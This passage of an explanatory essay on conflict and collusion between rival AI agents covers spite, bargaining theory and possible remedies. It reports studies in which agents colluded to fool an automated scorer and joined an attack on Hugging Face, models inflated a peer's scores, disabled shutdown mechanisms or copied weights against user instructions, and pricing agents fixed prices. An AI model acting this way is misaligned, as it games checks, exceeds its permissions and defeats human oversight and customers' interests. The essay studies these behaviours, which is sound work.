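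Competition in training can also make a model safer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) sets an attacking model against a defending one, which learns to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. The defender became noticeably harder to attack and remained at least as useful as before. The paper argues that such games are not zero-sum, since the attacker's gain does not exactly equal the defender's loss. The effect of competition on a model seems to depend on what the model has to do to win.

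### When an owner wants an aggressive agent

An owner might also give its agent a hostile objective on purpose, because a firm can sometimes earn more by handing its decisions to someone who isn't trying to maximise its profit. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to sell. A sells q and B sells r. The more they sell between them, the lower the price, so the profit on each unit is 30 − q − r. A's firm earns q(30 − q − r) and B's earns r(30 − q − r). If A has a spite weight of s, the earlier formula for spite becomes:

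u = (q − sr)(30 − q − r)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives A's best choice for any given r:

q = 15 − (1 − s)r/2

In this example, A's owner can increase its own profit by making its agent spiteful. If neither agent is spiteful, both sell 10 units and each firm earns 100. If A's owner gives its agent a spite weight of 1, the last term disappears, so A sells 15 units whatever B does. B's best reply is to cut its sales to 7.5 units. The profit on each unit falls to 7.5, but A's firm sells so much more that it earns 112.5, while B's earns only 56.25.

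B's owner can do the same. If B has a spite weight of t, its best reply to A is r = 15 − (1 − t)q/2. Putting this into the formula for A's profit gives

q × (15 − (1 + t)q/2)

which is highest when q = 15/(1 + t). A's owner will therefore choose whatever spite weight makes A sell that amount. If both owners reason this way, they end up with the same weight, s. Two agents with equal weights each sell 30/(3 − s) units, so

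15/(1 + s) = 30/(3 − s)

and s = 1/3. Each agent then sells 11.25 units, and each firm earns about 84.4.

| Spite weights of A and B | Units sold | Profit per unit | Profits of the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| 1 and 0 | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| 1/3 and 0 | 12 and 9 | 9 | 108 and 81 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 11.25 and 11.25 | 7.5 | 84.4 and 84.4 |
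| 1 and 1 | 15 and 15 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both owners would be better off with neutral agents, but if one switched back alone, its profit would fall from 84.4 to 81. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma even if neither bears the other any ill will. If developers selected both agents purely for beating each other, the agents would compete away all the profit, as the last row shows.

Customers would be pleased, since the firms sell more and charge less. Spite in this example only means selling aggressively, which is legal and often welcome. The same objective would be more worrying in an agent that could also lock its rival out of a shared system.

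The strategy works only if the rival can observe the objective and believes it will last. Suppose A's owner secretly gives it a spite weight of 1, while B assumes A is neutral and sells 10 units. A still sells 15, the profit on each unit falls to 5, and A's firm earns 75 instead of 100. An owner could publish its agent's instructions, but it could also rewrite them the next day, so a rival might reasonably ignore them. A rival that deals with the agent every day may learn the agent's objective from its behavior.

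The incentive also reverses when firms compete on price. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd studied the contracts that competing owners give their managers. When firms compete on quantity, owners reward managers with more than the extra profit from their decisions, which encourages managers to sell aggressively, but when firms compete on price, owners reward managers with less than that extra profit.

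To see why, suppose the products differ slightly, each firm has no costs, and the number of units it sells is 30 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Neutral agents charge 10, and each firm earns 200. If A has a spite weight of 1, it cuts its price to 7.5. B responds by cutting its own to about 9.4, and A's firm earns only about 183. A's owner would do better with a spite weight of about −0.26, which means A gives some positive weight to B's profit. A would then charge about 10.7, B would charge about 10.2, and both firms would earn slightly more than 200.

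Aggression therefore raises profit when it makes the rival back down, but lowers it when the rival responds in kind. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners in the quantity game depart less from plain profit maximisation when costs are uncertain.

Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017) show that the standard prediction that both owners will reward their managers for relative profit can fail when managers negotiate their own pay. That objection may be weaker for AI agents, which don't bargain over pay. But owners face other limits, because most will use a model whose developer has its own rules about how it may behave.

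An owner could create a spiteful objective without thinking of it as one. Taken literally, an ordinary-sounding business target such as "Stay ahead of our main competitor" makes the competitor's losses as valuable as the firm's own gains. Ramamoorthy and colleagues point out that leaderboards, agent arenas and systems in which agents bid for tasks already compare models with one another.

### Would the hostility survive?

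Developers work hard to train models to behave well, which works against lasting hostility. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that such training moves models away from how people do behave and towards how they ought to. If so, it should weaken the tendency to imitate human revenge. The Claude agents that kept cooperating over successive generations also suggest that good conduct can persist under competition.

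It is less clear what happens when the same model goes through both kinds of training. Macé and colleagues describe two possibilities, which depend on how much the order of training matters.

If early training affects what an agent learns later, the agent might first pick up rough tendencies, such as obstructing rivals whenever slots are scarce, and some of these could become a stable goal. An agent that understood it was in training might then behave well to protect that goal, and further training in good conduct would change its behaviour but not the goal.

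If the order of training doesn't matter much, an early tendency to obstruct other agents wouldn't last by itself. Whether the model ended up hostile would depend on the objective the developer trains towards and the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to find. A developer could then prevent spite by choosing a better objective, but an objective that rewarded beating other agents could still produce it, however good the model's early training had been.

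Some evidence suggests that later training can shift a bad disposition. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models to assess themselves before and after harmful training. Their average self-rated misalignment score rose from 0.04 to 0.90 after training on harmful answers to trivia questions, and to 0.39 after training on harmful code. The scores closely tracked how harmful the models' answers were, and they shifted again after training meant to realign the models. That is encouraging, but these models openly described themselves as misaligned, and a model hiding a goal would presumably give more reassuring answers.

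Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose alignment had otherwise failed, and they don't know how often developers will use training that encourages spite. At the port, much may depend on the owner, because a shipping firm that fine-tunes its agent to beat a competitor does this after the developer has finished training the agent to behave well.

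## Why might rival AI systems make peace or collude instead?

Even an agent trained to beat a competitor usually has a reason not to fight, because fighting wastes things that both sides want. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states would go to war when both expect a deal to leave them better off. His answer explains when rival AI systems might settle and when they might fight anyway.

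### A deal that both sides prefer

Suppose the port opens a new terminal with 100 slots for the coming year, and agents A and B must divide them between their firms. They could fight by locking each other out until one firm gave up and the other took every slot. Each has an even chance of winning, and each firm would lose the equivalent of 10 slots from the fighting itself.

Fighting then gets each firm 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 slots on average. Any division that gives A's firm between 40 and 60 slots leaves both firms better off than fighting. This bargaining range is 20 slots wide, which is the total that a fight would waste.

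If A had a 70% chance of winning, it would expect 60 slots from fighting and B would expect 20. B would get a worse deal, but both would still do better than fighting if they agreed to give A between 60 and 80 slots.

Spite narrows the range. If A's firm gets x slots and B's gets the rest, an agent A with spite weight s values the deal at x − s(100 − x). It values a fight at 40 − 40s, because each firm expects 40. A therefore prefers the deal when

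x > (40 + 60s)/(1 + s)

and B's condition is the mirror image.

| Spite weight of both agents | Fewest slots A accepts | Most slots B lets A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A spiteful agent is less deterred by the damage it would suffer in a fight, because its rival would be damaged too. When spite (s) reaches 1, an even split is the only division both agents would accept, and neither prefers it to fighting. Above 1, no division is acceptable to both.

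If only A is spiteful, though, its spite can earn its firm more. With a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B, the range for A's firm runs from 50 to 60 slots. If they settle in the middle, A's firm gets 55 slots instead of 50, provided B knows how spiteful A is.

### Why they might fight anyway

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Two of the obstacles to peace he describes would also affect rival AI systems.

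One obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win. If A and B each put their own chance at 70%, each expects 60 slots from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. For agents without spite, no division satisfies both once each is more than 60% confident of winning. With a spite weight of 0.5, the threshold falls to just over 53%, so a smaller misjudgement may be enough to start a fight.

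The agents could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, because seeming stronger lets it demand more. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are also unusually hard to judge. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict, and there is no history of such conflicts to learn from. Even if A knows which model B runs on, it may not know what tools or computing budget B's owner has provided.

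The other obstacle is that an agent may be unable to trust its rival to keep a deal. Suppose B learns that A's firm will soon switch to a better model, which will raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Only 10 of the year's 100 slots come up before the switch. Even if A let B have all 10, A could then demand at least 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 of the remaining 90. B would end up with at most 29 slots, but it can expect 40 by fighting now. Splitting the whole year evenly would be better for both firms than fighting now, but A would gain by breaking that deal after the upgrade.

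Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to stop a shift in power. He says sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, because rational rivals may be able to keep adjusting a deal as power slowly changes. A firm that replaces its agent's model overnight creates a sudden shift.

A third obstacle, a lack of shared limits, seems less serious between AI systems. Rivals often limit a conflict by stopping at an obvious line, such as a river or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would have few such lines in common, since an AI system may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. But A and B both have accounts and bookings, so each could understand the reason for a limit such as "cancel bookings, but never touch accounts".

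Rival AI systems would still have to trust each other to keep any peace they made. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI agents find the deals this theory predicts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs in the code-migration experiment. The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never made a concession, but the rules gave them little reason to.

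### Peace at the customers' expense

Agents that serve competing owners may collude rather than compete. In one experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent aiming to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost.

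When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

Matching prices alone doesn't prove collusion, because honest competitors with the same costs would also charge the same price, though it would be close to cost. Anthropic does describe the matching as collusion. A public board makes collusion easier because everyone sees a price cut at once.

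The threat of a price war can stop colluding agents from undercutting each other. Suppose four agents buy at 10 and sell at 15 to 100 customers, so each makes a profit of 125 a round. An agent that cuts its price to 14.99 gets every customer and makes 499, a gain of 374. If the others then sell at cost, it gives up the 125 a round it was making, so three rounds of price war wipe out the gain. With eight sellers it takes seven rounds, so cartels should be harder to sustain as they grow.

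Whether agents collude depends on their goals. Suppose each owner scores its agent on how much better it does than its rivals. If every agent charges the same price, they all score zero whether that price is high or low, so an agent scores no better in a cartel than in a price war. The scoring that could make agents spiteful could therefore also prevent collusion.

A cartel could also break down by accident. If a software fault lowered one agent's price, the others might mistake the cut for cheating and retaliate, just as A might retaliate for an accidental cancellation.

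### Does it help to think alike?

Two agents built on the same model may find it easier to agree. They are likely to make similar estimates of who would win a fight, which removes one cause of failed bargains. They may also settle on the same solution without discussing it. Goldstein mentions a game in which people win a prize if they all guess the same positive number, and they tend to choose 1.

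AI agents can be very good at matching each other's choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

But some problems require agents to make different choices. In the original dispute over one berth, the quickest solution is for one agent to insist and the other to give way. Identical agents with identical information can't arrange that unless their situations differ in some way they can use, such as which ship arrived first.

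Similarity also didn't help the Anthropic agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They could talk to each other, yet they all defected at once, which sharply reduced everyone's total reward. Perhaps they reasoned alike, so each worked out the same best time to betray the others.

This seems to conflict with Kundu and colleagues' finding that most models cooperated with a player they believed to be very similar to themselves. The difference may be that the researchers told the models how similar the other player was. An agent that doesn't think about the similarity doesn't have that reason to cooperate.

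A group of similar agents may be either very peaceful or very hostile. In a mixed group, one unusually forgiving agent might interrupt a feud, but a group of copies may not have one.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents have gone beyond cooperation and sacrificed their own chances for others. The main evidence comes from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident that occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks.

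OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run, so agents looked for volunteers and pressured them. One agent with a very large budget left worried that volunteering would lose it its chance of passing. Others urged it to volunteer, and it agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. A third told it to keep its word because the results would "save hundreds", and the delaying agent apparently did take part, citing fairness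 and the value to the others.

Both agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer in a way that would disqualify them, so volunteering was a smaller sacrifice. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the others would gain 0.3 passes in total and the agent would lose 0.02. A spite weight of −0.07, which is a very mild concern for others, would be enough to justify volunteering.

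A minority of participants joined the attack partly to help others. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, who could each have several motives. The agents classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

The incident is weak evidence about peace between rivals, because these agents came from one developer and had a common obstacle. Even so, they didn't always trust each other. One agent asked others to wait, found that shared files had since changed, and blamed someone "reckless or malign". After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

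In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for the sacrifices. Models may give in to pressure because their training makes them agreeable. They may have picked up solidarity from human writing. Their developers may have trained them in teams and rewarded the team's success.

These explanations have different implications for rivals. If the agents were merely agreeable, B might talk A into giving up slots, which would be peaceful but bad for A's firm. If the cause was team training, the loyalty might not extend to another firm's agents. Rubin stresses that all three explanations are still hypotheses.

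### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models also protect other models from being shut down. It tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each learned about its past dealings with another model but was not told to protect it. All eight did so in some cases, against their users' instructions.

Some AI models inflated a weak model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold (Fortune, 2026). Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to another server. Models did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, with rates of up to 99%.

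This counts against the idea that AI systems are naturally hostile to one another, but it doesn't show how they treat rivals. A better test of that would give the model something to gain from the other model's shutdown.

It is also unclear whether the models treated other AI systems better than they would treat anyone else. A second Fortune article (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". When others repeated the experiment with a human employee who might be fired, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI, which fits a general aversion to harm better than solidarity.

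### Would solidarity just move the boundary?

If AI systems came to see each other as one group, humans could become the outgroup. So far, models have shown little sign of turning against humans in this way. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested stopped favouring their own group when the other group was human.

Soffer and colleagues found something similar when they tested whose wrong answers models would adopt. Without groups, models adopted wrong answers 13.3% of the time. In a study that included both humans and AI systems, the rate rose to 17.4% when the wrong answer came from other AI systems. It was 11.8% when the answer came from humans, which wasn't significantly different from the rate without groups. But the rate fell to 6.9% when the answer came from a different family of AI models.

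The models therefore discounted unfamiliar AI systems more than people, which is hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to AI. Who they treated as being on their side seems to have depended on which division the prompt mentioned. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to humans may have kept the models from discounting people.

Groups of AI systems could still be hard for an outsider to correct. When a model's own group gave the wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, averaged across kinds of group, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. The effect was smallest when the outsider was human.

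AI systems can also harm people without seeing them as enemies. The agents in the Hugging Face incident rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. But METR's search of their records found at most six that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and justified it partly with the words "peers doing it". Anthropic's pricing agents likewise didn't need to feel ill will towards customers to overcharge them.

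Preventing solidarity among AI systems could make hostility between them more likely. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs, to make it harder for them to coordinate against humanity, and giving each one a strong national identity, so that it sides with its state rather than with other AI systems. An agent with similar loyalty to its firm might refuse to fix prices with B, but it might also be quicker to see a cancelled booking as an attack.

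## What could prevent or stop the escalation?

Which remedy works depends on why the agents are fighting. An accurate record of software faults could calm an agent that mistakes accidents for attacks, but it would not help with an agent that values its rival's losses. There is also less evidence for most remedies than for the causes, because most experiments so far have measured conflict rather than tried to stop it.

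### Who are you, and who sent you?

The agents in Anthropic's code-migration experiment began fighting partly because none of them knew that the others existed or what they were for. One remedy is to give every agent an identifier that lists its owner, its current task and a person to contact. The Go agent could then look up who had replaced its backend and find "migrating to Rust for a user", instead of inferring sabotage from a changed file. Many agents stopped fighting once they had worked out the same facts for themselves, which is indirect evidence that identifiers would help.

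It may be better to leave an agent's model family out of its identifier, because Del Giudice and colleagues found that groups split into factions whenever agents could see one another's model family. An owner's name could also divide agents into camps, so a port could keep the names on file and release them only after an incident.

An agent can also lie about its purpose. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident began to use cryptographic signatures, which can prove who sent a message but not that the message is true.

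### Stopping to ask a person

Even if an agent knows that the Go agent means well, the two still can't both build their own backend. Someone has to choose between incompatible instructions, and a simple rule would be for agents to stop and ask people to choose. Some of Anthropic's agents did this without any such rule.

Whether an agent should ask a person before acting depends on how quickly people answer. In the earlier lockout example, A could lose 1 point by locking B out, or do nothing and lose 4 points if B was hostile. Suppose A can also ask a person, which loses it half a point through delay but prevents the 4-point loss if the answer comes in time. If people answer in time 90% of the time, A should ask whenever it puts the chance that B is hostile above 14%, and should never lock B out. If they answer in time 80% of the time, A should still lock B out when it puts that chance above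 62.5%. If they answer in time only half the time, asking is never the best choice.

There may be very little time to stop an escalation. According to SIPRI, interacting trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. AI companies already use what SIPRI calls "circuit breakers", which call for a human when an agent crosses some threshold, but the companies' safety measures typically cover only one company's agents at a time. Fast agents would have to be stopped automatically, and a person consulted afterwards.

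Stopping also favours whichever system gains from the delay. If B already holds the berth, it can keep it by disputing every claim A makes. The port could remove this advantage by assigning the berth by lot until people decide who gets it.

### A shared record of accidents

Shared records address a different cause of escalation, misjudging how often accidents happen. Suppose the port keeps its own log of why each booking changed, which labels 90% of accidents as faults but also 10% of deliberate cancellations. As before, A starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that B is hostile, and wrongly believes that a harmless rival would interfere on only 20% of days, compared with 80% for a hostile one.

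With the log, a hostile B would produce a cancellation labelled as a fault on 8% of days (80% × 10%), and A expects a harmless B to do so on 18% (20% × 90%). Each accidental cancellation labelled as a fault is therefore evidence that B is harmless. Even if A never discovers that its 20% estimate is wrong, three of these in a row lower its suspicion to about 1%, whereas without the log they would raise it to 88%.

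This works only if B can't tamper with the log. If B could pass off more than 22.5% of its deliberate cancellations as faults, the label would no longer count in B's favour. A neutral party such as the port should therefore keep the log.

There is good evidence that agents act on shared records, since Chen could reverse their favouritism by changing the log. But Chen's logs recorded gifts, not the causes of accidents, so this result doesn't show whether agents would give a fault label appropriate weight.

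### Small concessions, announced in advance

Once both sides expect the worst, one may have to make the first friendly move. In 1962, the social psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). As the conflict-resolution writers Burgess and Burgess describe it, one side announces a series of small cooperative moves, starts making them and invites the other to join in. A forgiving strategy, by comparison, only softens the response to the other side's last move.

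At the port, A might announce that it will release one spare booking every morning this week, and will continue if B does the same. Without the announcement, B might assume a software fault had freed the slot, since faults move bookings on most days. Releasing only one booking a day limits A's loss if B gives nothing back.

Small steps are also weaker evidence that an agent is harmless. Suppose a harmless agent would release a slot 60% of the time and a hostile one 40% of the time, perhaps to make its rival less wary. If B starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that A is hostile, it would need to see three releases before that estimate fell below 25%, the point at which a lockout stops being worthwhile.

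Escalation is easier to reverse early. In Richardson's equations with a reaction strength of 1.1, conflict grows without limit, but A can reverse the growth with a large enough sudden cut in its blocking of B. The cut needed is about 2.4 units at time 2, 5.4 at time 10 and 40 at time 30. Each cut is larger than A's level of blocking at the time, so A would have to stop blocking B and start actively helping it.

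The evidence for GRIT comes from human conflicts. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a treaty banning them followed within two months. The two sides had already planned talks, so the announcement may not fully explain the treaty. Successes like this are also easier to remember than offers that the other side ignored.

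AI agents may not make conciliatory gestures on their own. No model made a concession in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, though the scoring discouraged concessions. An owner who wants an agent to make such gestures may have to instruct it to.

### Training without a reward for harm

None of this would calm a spiteful agent, because its hostility doesn't come from a mistaken belief. Macé and colleagues therefore propose changes to training that address the four ways they think spite could arise.

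| How training could produce spite | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Harming others raises an agent's score | Select agents on absolute performance, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills |
| Spite makes rivals back down | Remove games in which an agent gains by pushing because the other gives way |
| The model imitates vengeful people | Tell human trainers how to behave in their demonstrations, and filter the data |
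| A useful habit generalises badly | Search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalise spiteful responses |

Under absolute scoring, locking out a single harmless rival in the earlier example would lower A's score by 1 point instead of raising it by 3. A developer that can't avoid ranking agents against each other could add a bonus for the rival's payoff, which Macé and colleagues also suggest. Because the lockout takes 4 points from B's firm, the bonus would have to exceed three quarters of the rival's payoff for the lockout to lower A's score.

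Absolute scoring isn't enough by itself. Piche and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own points and still got greedy agents. Spite that makes rivals back down also earns an agent more points, so the second row of the table needs a separate remedy. Macé and colleagues would keep some zero-sum training, such as debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth.

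Spite is also hard to test for, because developers sometimes want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour. A test could let an agent give up some of its own reward to punish a rival that has wronged it, first when the two will meet again, and then when they never will and nobody else is watching. Punishment can't deter anyone in the second case, so an agent that still punishes may be spiteful. Macé and colleagues suggest also using alignment tools to question the reasoning behind an agent's punishments.

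They also think developers will need proof that these changes don't make a system much less competitive. The case for the changes is still mostly theoretical.

### Would a less spiteful agent get worse deals?

The main objection to reducing spite is that other agents may exploit a system they see as less spiteful. In the earlier bargain over the terminal's 100 slots, for example, A's firm could expect 5 extra slots if B knew that A was spiteful. Without that spite, the firm would lose them.

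Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small. A rival would have to notice the change and respond to it, but it may not know what determines the agent's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining. They also expect their proposals to matter most when alignment has failed. In that case the weaker bargainer would be a misaligned system, so a worse deal for it would matter less. They conclude that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

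Their second reply doesn't help a shipping firm whose agent works as intended. That firm might still prefer a neutral agent, because spite makes a deal harder to reach. For example, a neutral A might always settle for 50 slots, while a spiteful A gets 55 from each deal and 40 from each fight. The spiteful A then does worse on average if more than a third of its negotiations end in a fight.

### Agreeing on what counts as fair

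Two agents without spite can still fight if their developers trained them to have different ideas of a fair deal. Suppose A insists on an equal split of the 100 slots, while B insists on 58 because its firm's cargo is worth more. Accepting either demand would leave both firms better off than fighting, but the demands add up to 108 slots.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AI systems are more likely to come into conflict when companies develop them separately. It compares such systems to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Systems could also differ in their starting beliefs,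 so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff.

More intelligent agents wouldn't necessarily stop the escalation. Any standard of fairness favours one side, so the agents would have to bargain over which standard to use, and that bargaining could fail too. Developers may find it easier to agree on one because they don't yet know which standard would benefit them.

The article's toy model is a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends would rather go to any concert together than go alone, but prefer different composers. Here is a version for two developers, with illustrative payoffs:

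| | Developer 2 chooses equal shares | Developer 2 chooses shares by cargo value |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 chooses equal shares** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer 1 chooses shares by cargo value** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If one developer moves first, the other does best by adopting the same standard. If they choose at the same time, they may pick different standards. With these payoffs, there is one equilibrium in which each developer chooses its own favourite 60% of the time. They then end up with different standards 52% of the time and average 1.2 points each. Either developer could have guaranteed both of them at least 2 points by announcing that it would accept the other's choice.

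If two rival AI systems play the game repeatedly, neither gains by secretly breaking an agreement, but each may hold out for the outcome it prefers in the hope that the other gives in. A close race between developers resembles the version of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. Coordination is nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer's system might then dominate anyway.

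The model is based on the assumption that developers know they have a problem. Developers who don't know this might still arrive at compatible systems by trial and error, by using a bargaining module from the same supplier, or by building a joint system to share costs, as European countries did with the CERN physics laboratory. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers coordination less likely in this case. Even identical training can produce incompatible agents because of random differences at the start.

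Rival companies could test how their systems interact before release. SIPRI's researchers recommend neutral test environments for this, and found no framework that required or enabled laboratories to test their agents against each other. Requiring new systems to work with existing ones, however, could lead developers to rush their releases so that everyone else has to adapt to them.

### When cooperation between developers looks like a cartel

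Competition law may discourage developers from talking to each other at all. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

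Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be useful because the possible agreements range from a common format for reporting software faults, which looks like an ordinary technical standard, to a common rule for how agents divide customers or profits, which would be much harder to defend.

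### Talking without colluding

Letting rival agents communicate can reduce conflict, but it can also help them collude. Messages reduced the number of wars in Chupilkin's games, while Anthropic's pricing agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. A seller could also use Osgood's method to collude, ending a price war by announcing a small price rise and inviting its rivals to follow.

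Absolute scoring involves a similar trade-off, because it removes the reward for harming rivals but makes high prices for everyone attractive.

Closing the channels wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic's agents went on to match prices using a public board. Limiting what agents can discuss and letting others read their messages may work better. The port could allow messages about identity, faults and lockouts, ban messages about prices and customers, and let the port authority read the channel. Agents might still hide an offer inside a false fault report, but the authority could check the reports against its own log.

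A useful test is whether an agreement harms anyone outside it. A third firm would benefit if A and B stopped locking each other out, but not if they divided the best slots between themselves.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Rival states have no higher authority over them, so they depend on what they tell each other. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published nearly the same two commitments: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

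The published commitments are statements of intent rather than a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitments also don't define what counts as an incident or specify who would answer a call.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations. The narrower version might leave out a small cyberattack that starts a larger conflict.

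China's account is more general. In Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

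The incident channel is meant to keep one state from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It can help only if the state that had the accident admits it and the other believes the explanation. The models in Payne's simulation never disclosed their accidents. Human control is meant to keep agents from escalating faster than anyone can intervene, but it offers little protection if officials simply approve what a model recommends.

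It would also be hard to check whether either state kept such a promise. A Cold War treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation.
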